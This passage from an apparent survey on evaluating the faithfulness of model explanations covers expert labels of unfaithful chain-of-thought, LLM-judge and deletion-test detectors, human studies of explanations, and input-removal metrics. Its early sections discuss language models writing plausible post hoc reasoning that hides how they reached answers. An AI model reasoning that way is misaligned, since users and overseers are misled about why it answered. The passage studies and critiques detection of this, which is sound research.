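|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong | 189 | 204 | 52% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that a correct answer is not enough to show faithful reasoning, since the correlation between correctness and faithfulness is only 0.286. That is fair, but a reasoning chain was still more than twice as likely to be labeled unfaithful if its answer was wrong.

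This could be a real difference between the chains. A model that can't solve a problem may guess and then produce a plausible reason for its answer, which is less likely when it can solve the problem. Shen and colleagues favour this view, arguing that models tend to make up plausible but misleading explanations when they lack domain knowledge. On the logic questions, 38% of the labels for hard problems were "unfaithful", compared with 18% for easy ones.

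Alternatively, the labels may depend partly on correctness. The instruction sheet does not list the correct answer among the things to read, but an expert will often know it or work it out, and may then be more suspicious of a chain that reaches a wrong answer. The signs could also produce the pattern on their own, because skipped steps, contradictions and irrelevant arguments are flaws in reasoning, and flawed reasoning leads to wrong answers more often. If a chain accurately reports a model's bad reasoning, the experts may well label it unfaithful, even though they were instructed not to count errors. The figures for hard and easy problems also fit this explanation, since models get more of the hard ones wrong.

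An experiment could test part of this by showing annotators the same chain with and without telling them that its answer is wrong. It would reveal any effect of knowing the outcome, but not the effect of treating flaws as signs of unfaithfulness.

### How detection methods scored

Shen and colleagues used the labels to score eleven ways of detecting unfaithful chains. The two baselines were random guessing and perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to a language model. Five methods changed something, such as a step in the chain or the order of the answer options, and checked whether the answer changed. Two analysed the probabilities the model assigned to words. The last two used another language model as a judge. Step-Judge looked for errors in each step, and Faithful-Judge assessed the faithfulness of the whole chain.

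The scores are F1 values on a scale of 100, this time combining the share of flagged chains that the experts had labelled unfaithful with the share of those labelled chains that the method flagged. Averaged over the four domains, with equal weight for each model, they come to:

| Method | Llama and Qwen | GPT-4o-mini and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful-Judge | 72 | 52 |
| Step-Judge | 64 | 45 |
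| Adding mistakes | 52 | 38 |
| Tracing the answer's probability | 47 | – |
| Early answering | 45 | 37 |
| Random guessing | 40 | 25 |
| Paraphrasing | 39 | 40 |
| Shuffling answer options | 38 | 30 |
| Information gain | 38 | – |
| Removing steps | 37 | 35 |
| Perplexity | 37 | – |

For Llama and Qwen, six of the nine methods that don't use a judge have an F1 no higher than about 40, which random guessing also achieves. Shen and colleagues conclude that judges are the most effective detectors. They also conclude that stronger models write more deceptive chains, since scores fall for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. The second conclusion is doubtful because the score for random guessing falls as well. F1 tends to be lower when there are fewer unfaithful chains to find. On the logic questions, Faithful-Judge had a lower F1 for GPT-4o-mini than for Llama (71.2 against 77.7) but agreed more with the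 experts (kappa of 58.8 against 45.6).

The judges' lead also needs a qualification. The prompt for evaluating faithfulness gives a language model nearly the same definitions as the experts' instruction sheet, including the two types of unfaithful reasoning and the rule that errors are allowed. The judge reads the same kind of material as the experts. Its high score shows that it applies the definitions much as they did, but neither the judge nor the experts observe what effect the chain had on the answer.

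### The reanalysis of the benchmark

Angdembay and colleagues found a somewhat stronger link between faithfulness labels and answer correctness in the released data than the paper's counts suggest. The experts had labelled as unfaithful 233 of the 514 chains with wrong answers (45%) and 107 of the 789 with correct answers (14%). The project's documentation had also swapped the label codes for correct and wrong answers, an error the maintainers corrected in July 2026.

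The reanalysis reports AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen unfaithful chain above a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Labeling a chain unfaithful whenever its answer was wrong gave 0.696, which matched or beat every purpose-built measure except a language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini, which reached 0.782 without seeing the correct answers.

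Correctness can't help a method when chains with correct answers are evaluated separately from chains with wrong answers. The judge scored 0.830 on the correct group and 0.679 on the wrong group, so the labels contain something beyond correctness that another reader can pick up. The other measures had some success on the correct group, but Angdembay and colleagues detected no success on the wrong group.

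One measure deletes the steps of a reasoning chain one at a time and records how much the probability of the answer changes, on the assumption that the answer depends on the chain if the chain is faithful. It did worse than guessing at identifying the chains that experts had called faithful, with an AUROC of 0.349. Among chains with correct answers, the average change was 0.230 for those the experts had called faithful and 0.405 for those they had called unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a model that is justifying a given answer relies on the text it has written.

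### When a causal test and the labels disagree

The deletion test and the experts may be measuring different things, so this result doesn't show that the test is wrong. Suppose a model can add 17 and 25 without writing out the steps, but writes them out anyway. Deleting a line leaves the answer at 42, so the test correctly shows that the answer didn't depend on that line. The experts may also be right that the line describes the addition the model performed. In the opposite case, the experts call a chain of reasoning post hoc because it reads like an excuse for an answer chosen in advance, but deleting a step changes the answer, so the text did influence it.

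Sun points out that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it, so how to validate them remains an open problem. A disagreement between a test and the human labels counts against the test only if there is a reason to trust the labels more. The high kappa is not such a reason, as explained above. Angdembay and colleagues advise against using deletion scores as ground truth unless they have been validated against human labels, but this assumes that the human labels are valid.

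Angdembay and colleagues also have some evidence that doesn't come from annotators. They collected problems that a model had got wrong but then answered correctly when the prompt suggested the answer, keeping only chains that didn't mention the suggestion. They compared these with chains from problems the model had solved unaided. The deletion test again did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. This is evidence against using deletion scores to measure whether a chain reveals why the model gave its answer. However, when the researchers ran the problems again without the suggestion, the models solved 59% of them, so the suggestion may not have caused every change of answer. The comparison chains also came from problems the model could solve, where the researchers would expect deletions to matter less anyway.

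They also respond to the worry that correctness influenced the experts, noting that the contrast between correct and wrong answers is the same when they use the benchmark's separate yes-or-no label for unfaithfulness. But the same annotators produced that label, so it would carry the same influence. More interestingly, a simple classifier trained on Llama's internal states could partly separate faithful from unfaithful labels among wrong answers (AUROC 0.67), while a classifier trained on features of the text failed. This suggests that the labels correspond to something in the model. However, the researchers recorded those states as the model reread its finished chain, so the classifier may be detecting how the model represents a badly argued text.

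### Language models in place of annotators

Expert labels are slow to collect, so researchers increasingly use language models as judges and people to check them. Pham and colleagues, for example, built their training data from labels on which several language-model judges agreed, and used human annotators only for a test set of reasoning chains on which the judges disagreed. Small models trained on this data could match larger ones at finding unsupported steps.

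Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialChain*, report an unusually detailed check of a judge. Nine models answered questions about the positions of objects in photographs, such as whether there are kittens to the right of the bread. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the faithfulness of their reasoning from 0 to 1 with the help of a list of the objects in each picture and their positions. Six people scored 198 of the chains by the same rubric while looking at the pictures, with two people working independently on each chain. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the chains in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated, came out as follows:

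| Raters compared | Faithfulness | Correctness of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.443 | 0.673 |
| Judge and one person | 0.488 | 0.655 |
| Judge and the two people's consensus | 0.574 | 0.679 |

People agreed much less about faithfulness than about whether the answer was right, and without discussion their agreement on faithfulness was modest. The judge agreed with a person slightly more than another person did. Sousa and colleagues treat agreement between people as the upper limit for any rater and conclude that the judge has reached it.

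The true ceiling is higher, because noise in both people's scores lowers the correlation between them. If their errors are independent and of similar size, as is usually assumed, a judge that captured exactly what the two people have in common would correlate with each of them at about √0.443 = 0.67. A correlation of 0.488 therefore leaves considerable room for improvement.

A second judge, GPT-5.6, correlated with the first at 0.74, so the two judges agreed far better than the two people did. Their absolute numbers still differed widely. Sousa and colleagues call a correct answer a "shortcut" if the judge gives its reasoning a faithfulness score of 0.5 or less. For the best-performing model, 22% of correct answers were shortcuts under Claude's scores and 47% under GPT-5.6's. The ranking of the nine models was nearly the same under both judges, so it is safer to rely on than either percentage.

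The scores reflect whether the written reasoning refers to the objects and relations in the picture, which is closer to Pham and colleagues' context faithfulness. Neither the judge nor the human raters tested whether a model had taken a shortcut. In 56 cases the judge gave a low score and the people gave a high one. The reasoning chains in these cases were about as long as the ones the judge scored highly, but they mentioned fewer spatial relations (7.7 on average against 10.4). Neither the judge nor the people could tell whether a model had used the relations it mentioned, or had used others it left out.

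*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared a judge's scores with a causal measurement. GPT-4o rated the plausibility of models' explanations, using the human explanations in e-SNLI and another dataset as references, and the researchers scored faithfulness by intervening on the models' internal states. The two scores were positively correlated, more strongly on the other dataset than on e-SNLI, so explanations that resemble human ones aren't always less faithful. But the sample was small, and the comparison was between models. Larger models generally wrote better explanations, which could raise both scores together, so the correlation may not help anyone decide which of two explanations from the same model is faithful.

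## Experiments on how people rate and use explanations

Annotations record which reasons people consider good, but not how people use the explanations they are given. To study this experimentally, researchers vary the explanation, the model or the task and measure how participants' ratings, predictions or decisions change.

### Reading a heat map

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read the colours of a heat map over text as intended. They showed 50 people 150 sentences from English reviews and presented random colour intensities as the importance scores of a sentiment model. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The colour showed that importance, so the ratings should have depended only on the colour.

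Colour had by far the strongest effect, but ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and were higher in short sentences than in long ones. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour. One participant didn't see why a full stop would be important and gave it a 3, although it was red.

Suppose a faithful heat map of the 58-year-old's CV gives "58" and "bookkeeper" the same shade. Many readers would probably think "bookkeeper" is more important because it is longer. Their ratings of the heat map would then be based on a slight misreading of it.

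The effect of word length appeared again with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and with 60 people who saw scores computed from a real model. The other effects were less stable. Sentence length had an effect in the German experiment but not with the real scores, and sentiment had an effect only in the original experiment. Schuff and colleagues also replaced the colours with a bar chart, which removed the effect of word length but left most of the other distortions.

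Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) report in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* that neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. In a similar experiment on Wikipedia sentences, they showed random scores to 64 participants and Shapley scores to another 36. With random scores, a strongly coloured "New" could raise the perceived importance of "York", while a strongly coloured neighbour from outside the phrase lowered it. With Shapley scores, the word to the right had more influence within phrases. The experiment also confirmed the effect of word length, with stronger evidence than for neighbouring words. In the random-score data, the p-value for word length was below 0.0001, compared with 0.002 to 0.049 for the significant neighbour effects.

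### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits one's prior beliefs instead of by its logic. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) illustrates it with two arguments. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. If all cats are animals and no animals can fly, then no cats can fly. Both are valid, but people reject the one about birds more often.

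González and colleagues argue that the same bias distorts forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output. If the model usually gives the answer that a person would give, participants can predict it by answering the question themselves, and researchers then credit the explanation for the correct predictions. González and colleagues propose including models that behave in ways people don't expect.

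In their prediction experiment, 123 crowdworkers read a question and a Wikipedia passage and marked the words they thought a model would choose as its answer. After each guess, they saw the model's actual answer. The good model was right about 75% of the time. The researchers had trained the bad model to answer with the question's last word, wherever it first appeared in the passage. For example, it would answer "Who founded the bakery?" with "bakery". The researchers also tested both models on adversarial passages, which contain a distractor sentence that can fool a model but rarely fools a person.

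Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw the ten words with the highest scores from either a plain gradient method or Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. These are the shares of predictions that matched the model's answer:

| Model and passages | No explanation | Plain gradients | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, original | 45% | 79% | 84% |
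| Good model, adversarial | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| Bad model, original | 16% | 69% | 58% |
| Bad model, adversarial | 12% | 72% | 63% |

Without explanations, participants predicting the bad model's answers on the original passages gave the correct answer 48% of the time and the model's answer only 16% of the time. They kept doing this even though they saw the model's answer after every question. Explanations helped a lot, but the better method depended on the model. In the usual test, which uses a good model and ordinary passages, Integrated Gradients was ahead by 5 points. For the bad model, plain gradients were ahead by 9 to 11 points.

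This reversal depends on González and colleagues' decision to discard the first 15 of each participant's 35 answers as training. With all 35 included, plain gradients score higher in all four rows, by 82% to 71% in the top one. So part of the difference between the methods is how quickly people learn to use them. Each of the experiment's twelve conditions also had a different group of only about ten participants, so differences between those people could account for some of the gaps.

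Participants may also have found the answer in the highlighted words without learning anything about how the model chose it. For the good model on ordinary passages, they marked the correct answer 46% of the time without highlights and 81% to 88% of the time with them.

In a separate experiment, 48 participants saw the highlights from two models side by side and chose the model that would perform better in general. Between the good model and the bad one, they chose correctly 89% of the time with plain gradients and 95% with Integrated Gradients, but the difference was not significant. The researchers then replaced the bad model with a medium one, whose F1 score was about 20 points below the good model's. Participants still chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients but only 52% with Integrated Gradients, which is about chance. Half of the comments on Integrated Gradients were complaints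 about irrelevant highlighted words, compared with about 15% for plain gradients.

An evaluator who used only the easy comparison would have concluded that both methods work. But neither experiment establishes which method is more faithful. González and colleagues acknowledge that Integrated Gradients may be the more faithful one, and that highlights crowdworkers found irrelevant might be useful to an engineer.

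Researchers can also control for prior beliefs by inventing a domain in which participants have none. González and colleagues cite earlier work in which people judged a system that recommended recipes and medicines to aliens.

### Prediction with control groups

People can predict a model correctly because they know the task, because they learned from seeing its outputs, or because the explanation taught them something. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, designed an experiment to isolate the last of these. Participants studied images together with a classifier's outputs and heat maps, then predicted its outputs for new images. The new images had no heat maps, so nobody could read the output off the explanation. The researchers scored each method by

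Utility = P(correct prediction, trained with explanations) / P(correct prediction, trained without explanations).

Another control group trained with heat maps that highlighted visually striking parts of the image and were unrelated to the classifier. This tested whether any heat map would help by making people pay more attention.

The study gathered data from 1,150 people and analysed about 240 for each of three tasks. In one, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. In another, it distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which is hard for laypeople. The third used two species of fox that the classifier often confused. For the huskies and the foxes, half of the classifier's outputs were wrong, so someone who simply recognised the animals would predict only 50% of them. Averaged over three test sessions, participants predicted the following shares correctly:

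| Shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Heat map unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |

On the leaves, people who saw SmoothGrad explanations scored 85% and people who saw no explanation scored 75%, so the explanations added only about 10 points. The control group is necessary because comparing the 85% with guessing would have suggested a gain of 35 points. The unrelated heat maps didn't produce comparable gains, so extra attention can't explain the improvement.

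The best method again depended on the task. Grad-CAM was the most useful method for the huskies, with a utility of 1.34, while Saliency helped little with them but was among the best for the leaves. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heat map shows which parts of an image the classifier uses but not what it detects there. Someone who knows that the ears matter still doesn't know whether pointed or rounded ears make the output "red fox". In line with this, methods were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked similar in both classes.

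Instead of using a separate control group, an experiment can have the same people predict a model's behavior before and after they see explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses this two-phase design for language models' explanations of themselves. Colin and colleagues object to an earlier design that always showed people the same images first without explanations and then with them, because people may improve just from practice.

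Even with good controls, a correct prediction doesn't prove that the explanation identified the cause. Suppose recruiters learn from an explanation of the CV model that an early graduation year leads to a "weak" rating. They would predict most ratings correctly even if the model ignored graduation years and used only birth dates, because people who graduated earlier are usually older. To find out which one the model uses, the evaluator would need CVs that combine an early birth date with a recent graduation year, such as those of people who graduated late.

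Colin and colleagues also compared utility with a common faithfulness score, which measures how far the classifier's confidence drops when the pixels the explanation ranks as most important are removed. The relation was weak and, if anything, negative. They conclude that such scores predict utility poorly, which is reasonable for the methods they tested. But this doesn't show that the scores fail to measure faithfulness, since a faithful explanation can be too complex to use.

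### Ratings, trust and decisions

Most users are making a decision, not trying to predict a model, and may barely look at the explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two situations using photographs of 24 meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on the plate, and was right 75% of the time. The explanation was either four similar plates or a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

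In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's judgement. In the other, 102 people made the judgement themselves, and 65 of them saw both the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Each person who saw explanations saw both types.

| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
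| Deciding: preferred this type | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences and trust ratings both reversed between the two experiments, although the differences in trust were only 0.15 and 0.24 points on a five-point scale. The people making decisions preferred the ingredient lists but caught more of the AI's errors when they saw similar plates. The results of the prediction experiment did not indicate this 15-point difference. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

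The prediction experiment needed a control group because participants could do well without using the explanations. They knew the true fat content of each plate, and the AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who always predicted the true answer would have scored about 75%, well above the 64% that participants achieved.

These results are good evidence that ratings and prediction tasks can mislead a designer who wants to improve decisions. But the AI was simulated, so neither type of explanation was more faithful to it than the other, and the results don't establish how well ratings or prediction tasks measure faithfulness.

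In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) studied what they call "bogus" explanations, which are plausible but unfaithful by design. Eighty people used the lyrics and a 20-second clip to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last. They then saw the predictions of a supposed AI, which were right half the time, and could change their answers. Half the participants also saw explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

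Participants relied heavily on their own intuitions. In both groups, they switched to the AI's answer in only 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them. Seven of the 40 people given explanations switched at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without. The group given explanations reported somewhat more trust, with a median of −0.22 compared with −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2, but only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire. Spillner and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in switching or in perceptions of the AI.

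People who had no explanation resisted the AI just as much as those who had one, so the resistance doesn't show that participants recognized the explanations as unfaithful. Some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, although the AI supposedly knew only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. No participant remarked on this, and most of those who commented on plausibility found the explanations at least somewhat plausible. The study had no group with faithful explanations, so it can't show whether people would have distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

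### Explanations and reasoning from language models

Recent experiments with language models also show a gap between ratings and performance. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested five groups of 25 high-school graduates. Each participant saw eight problems from an engineering entrance exam with DeepSeek R1's answers, half of which were wrong, and had to say which answers were correct. Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

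| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures support this only weakly. The reasoning text left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, and the one-sided argument raised it by about 4 percentage points. Wrong answers made up the largest share of accepted answers, 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation. Showing arguments both for and against an answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, but the groups were so small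 that this advantage needs confirmation.

Participants rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written it after R1 answered. They rated R1's own reasoning text least helpful. That text may not be faithful either, and its length may have put people off, but the ratings didn't favour the explanation most closely connected to the process that produced the answer. Participants judged 55.8% of answers correctly when they found the reasoning text helpful, compared with 66.7% when they didn't.

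People also misjudge which parts of a reasoning text matter, as Levy and colleagues found in their sentence-deletion experiment. One question concerned the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." The model's text changed when "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" was deleted, but not when the obvious source was, an earlier sentence giving the same distance. The model could still find the distance in the maths problem itself. Neither a background in science or technology, familiarity with reasoning texts, nor more time spent on a question significantly affected accuracy. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that language-model judges fell well short of the achievable accuracy on a similar task, identifying consequential steps.

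### Measured biases and conjectured causes

The experiments measured how people responded, but the reasons for those responses are mostly conjectures by the researchers:

| Measured effect | Conjectured cause |
|---|---|
| Longer words seem more important in a heat map | They cover a larger coloured area |
| Emotionally strong words seem more important | Readers consider what would matter to themselves |
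| Neighbouring words change a word's perceived importance | Readers take in phrases as wholes and unrelated words separately |
| People predict the correct answer when the model gives another | They rely on quick, intuitive thinking, especially when paid per task |
| Preferences differ between predicting and deciding | People avoid mental effort when the task allows it |
| People rarely give up their own answer for the AI's | Having committed to an answer makes them attached to it |
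| People find a one-sided argument most helpful | Training on human feedback teaches models to write satisfying text |

The effect of word length disappeared with bar charts, which give every word the same area, and this supports the explanation for that effect. The evidence for the role of mental effort is weaker. Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud while judging the meals, which made them engage with the explanations. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as the people predicting the AI had done.

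Belief bias may explain why people misread language models' reasoning, but this too is a conjecture. Readers in Levy and colleagues' experiment may have chosen the sentences a person would have relied on. Testing this would require a comparison like that of González and colleagues, between a model that reasons as readers expect and one that doesn't.

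## Tests that remove parts of the input

Removal tests automate what the recruiter did by editing the CV. An evaluator deletes or alters the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important, runs the model again and measures how much the model's score changes. This is the simplest causal proxy because nobody has to write a new CV.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Let x be the input, R the rationale and s(x) the model's score for the output being explained. For a classifier, s is usually the probability of the class the model predicted for the original input. Evaluators keep using that class's probability after deleting part of the input, even if another class is now more probable.

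DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two most common measures along with the human-marked rationales in ERASER:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Higher comprehensiveness is better, because deleting the real reason should remove the support for the output. Lower sufficiency is better, because the real reason alone should support the output almost as well as the whole input does. The name is misleading, since a high "sufficiency" means that the rationale is not sufficient. Suppose a model gives the label "weak" a probability of 0.90 for a full CV, 0.30 without the marked words, and 0.80 with only the marked words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.10, both fairly good.

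Evaluators score a feature attribution by treating its highest-scoring words as the rationale. The cut-off matters because a rationale that contains the entire text always has a perfect sufficiency of 0. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) follows the usual practice of averaging scores across cut-offs at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

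Infidelity uses the attribution scores themselves. In the notation of Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, φ is the list of scores and I is a change to the input, so that the model now receives x − I. The explanation predicts that the model's score will drop by φ·I, the sum of each attribution score times the change in its feature. Infidelity is the mean squared gap between the predicted and the observed drop:

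infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²].

If two words have attribution scores of 0.3 and 0.2, deleting both should lower the model's score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.4, the squared gap is 0.01, and a smaller squared gap is better. A weaker test checks only whether the attribution scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the original input and its output for a reference input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods that guarantee this sum pass trivially.

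### Two small models

An explanation can score well on comprehensiveness and poorly on sufficiency, or the reverse. For example, two models might screen an applicant who has qualifications A and B, the only two they look for. The first model requires only one of them, such as an accounting degree or a bookkeeping certificate. The second requires both, such as the certificate and a work permit. In each case, the explanation names only A.

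| Model | Score with A and B | Score without A | Score with only A | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (worst) | 0 (best) |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (best) | 1 (worst) |

Comprehensiveness tests whether the output depends on the named part when the rest of the input stays in place. Sufficiency tests whether the named part is enough without the rest. "The model accepted the applicant because of A" could mean either. An explanation that names both A and B scores perfectly on both tests whether the model requires both qualifications or accepts either one, so it doesn't show how many the applicant needed.

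Infidelity is the same for the two models. Suppose the evaluator deletes A, B or both, each a third of the time, and the explanation gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. The predicted drops are 1, 0 and 1. The actual drops are 0, 0 and 1 if either qualification is enough, and 1, 1 and 1 if the model needs both. The explanation is wrong about one deletion in each model, so its infidelity is 1/3 for each. The scores that minimize infidelity are 1/3 for each qualification in the "either" model and 2/3 in the "both" model. Even these leave an infidelity of 1/9, because the effects of A and B aren't additive.

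Shanklin and colleagues built one four-feature model on which all three criteria disagree. The full input scores 20. Deleting feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 points, respectively. Infidelity is calculated here from only these single deletions, while the other two criteria use each explanation's top two features as the rationale.

| Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
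|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one criterion. Features 3 and 4 are largely redundant with each other, so deleting either one has little effect, while deleting both causes a 19-point drop. This example has no noise, so more data or a more careful experiment wouldn't settle which explanation is the most faithful.

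### Removing features in order

Instead of choosing a cut-off, an evaluator can remove features one after another, most important first, and plot the model's score. A faithful ranking should make the curve fall quickly. The usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC),

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σ (s(x) − s(xₖ)), summed over k = 1, …, L,

where xₖ is the input after k removals and L is the total number of removals. Evaluators also run the curve in reverse, removing the least important features first, in which case the score should stay high for as long as possible. Insertion curves start from an input with everything removed and restore the most important features first.

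*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) combines the two removal orders for classifiers that divide a picture into 196 patches. It subtracts the area under the most-important-first curve from the area under the least-important-first curve. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the results for two methods were:

| Method | Least important first (high is good) | Most important first (low is good) | Difference |
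|---|---|---|---|
| BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 |
| AGCAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 |

BiCAM has the better total, but AGCAM does slightly better when the important patches are removed first. BiCAM's lead therefore depends on giving both removal orders equal weight.

Comparing scores between models is even riskier. If a model needs only one of A and B, its score stays at 1 after one removal and drops to 0 after two, so the AOPC is (0 + 1)/3 = 1/3. If a second model needs both, its score drops to 0 after the first removal and the AOPC is (1 + 1)/3 = 2/3. The order of removal doesn't affect either AOPC, so every explanation of the second model scores twice as high as every explanation of the first. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows this problem with toy models and warns that it undermines conclusions in many influential studies. It proposes rescaling the score by the lowest and highest values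 possible for the model, which takes a lot of computation.

Some tests use the whole range of attribution scores instead of a cut-off, so the amount of text they remove depends on how a method distributes its scores. These tests can penalise a method for that distribution alone. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adjusts for the expected loss of information, which makes comparisons between explanations of language models fairer. The adjusted curves still distinguish methods that find a small sufficient set of words from those that find everything relevant.

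### Inputs unlike the training data

The main technical objection to removal tests is that they create inputs unlike any in the model's training data. Deleting "58" from the CV leaves "aged , with six years of experience". The deletion does change the score, but the change may come from the strange gap rather than the loss of the age.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this problem can be. Their image classifier got 76.68% of ImageNet pictures right. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained new models on pictures damaged in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently still contained most of what a classifier needs, but the original model could not use it. Some of the gap may also reflect the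 new models learning to use sparse pixels.

Odd inputs can distort the comparison between explanations unless they lower every explanation's results by the same amount. Hooker and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative. They tested the worst possible ranking of features, with the 12 useless ones at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all the useless features and started removing the informative ones.

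The replacement value can also favour explanation methods that use the same value internally, a criticism that Colin and colleagues mention. For example, Integrated Gradients often measures importance relative to a black image, which would give it an advantage in a test that replaces removed pixels with black ones.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues propose to solve the problem with a procedure they call ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They compute an explanation for every training and test image, replace the pixels it ranks as most important with the average colour, train a new model from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. They rate an explanation method higher if accuracy drops more. The procedure takes a lot of computation. They trained five models on each of 540 altered datasets, including some in which they kept the important pixels instead of removing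 them.

On all three image collections, the standard methods of plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, did far better.

However, a removal test on the original model shows what that model relies on, while ROAR, because it retrains the model, measures whether the removed features held information about the correct answer that a new model can't find elsewhere. Suppose the CV model uses birth dates and a faithful explanation names them. After an evaluator deletes every birth date, a retrained model can estimate age from graduation years and do almost as well. ROAR would then give the faithful explanation a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. They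 recommend removing different amounts and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. ROAR also scores only an explanation method as a whole, so it can't show whether a particular explanation, such as one given to the 58-year-old applicant, is faithful.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that an explanation containing no information about the model can get a better ROAR score than a truthful one. In their example, the correct answer is always the first of two coin flips, but the model may rely on either flip. A truthful explanation names the flip that the model uses. An explanation that names the first flip regardless of the model scores better, because removing that flip always removes the information needed to determine the correct answer.

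Their experiments suggest that something similar happens with real images. Blurring a heat map can't add information about the model, because it uses only the heat map, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. The shape of the removed area seems to be responsible. Models retrained on bird photographs reached 62% accuracy when a random 90% of the pixels were removed, but 5% when one random rectangle of the same size was removed. Neither choice depends on what a model uses, but removing scattered pixels leaves traces of the whole bird.

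The blurring result is weaker evidence against ROAR than the random rectangles result, because blurring might make a noisy heat map more accurate. Smoothing a grainy photograph can likewise bring it closer to the real scene, even though it adds no information. Random rectangles have no such explanation. The rectangles result is also a reason to be careful with Hooker and colleagues' ranking, because they noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects.

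### More natural replacements

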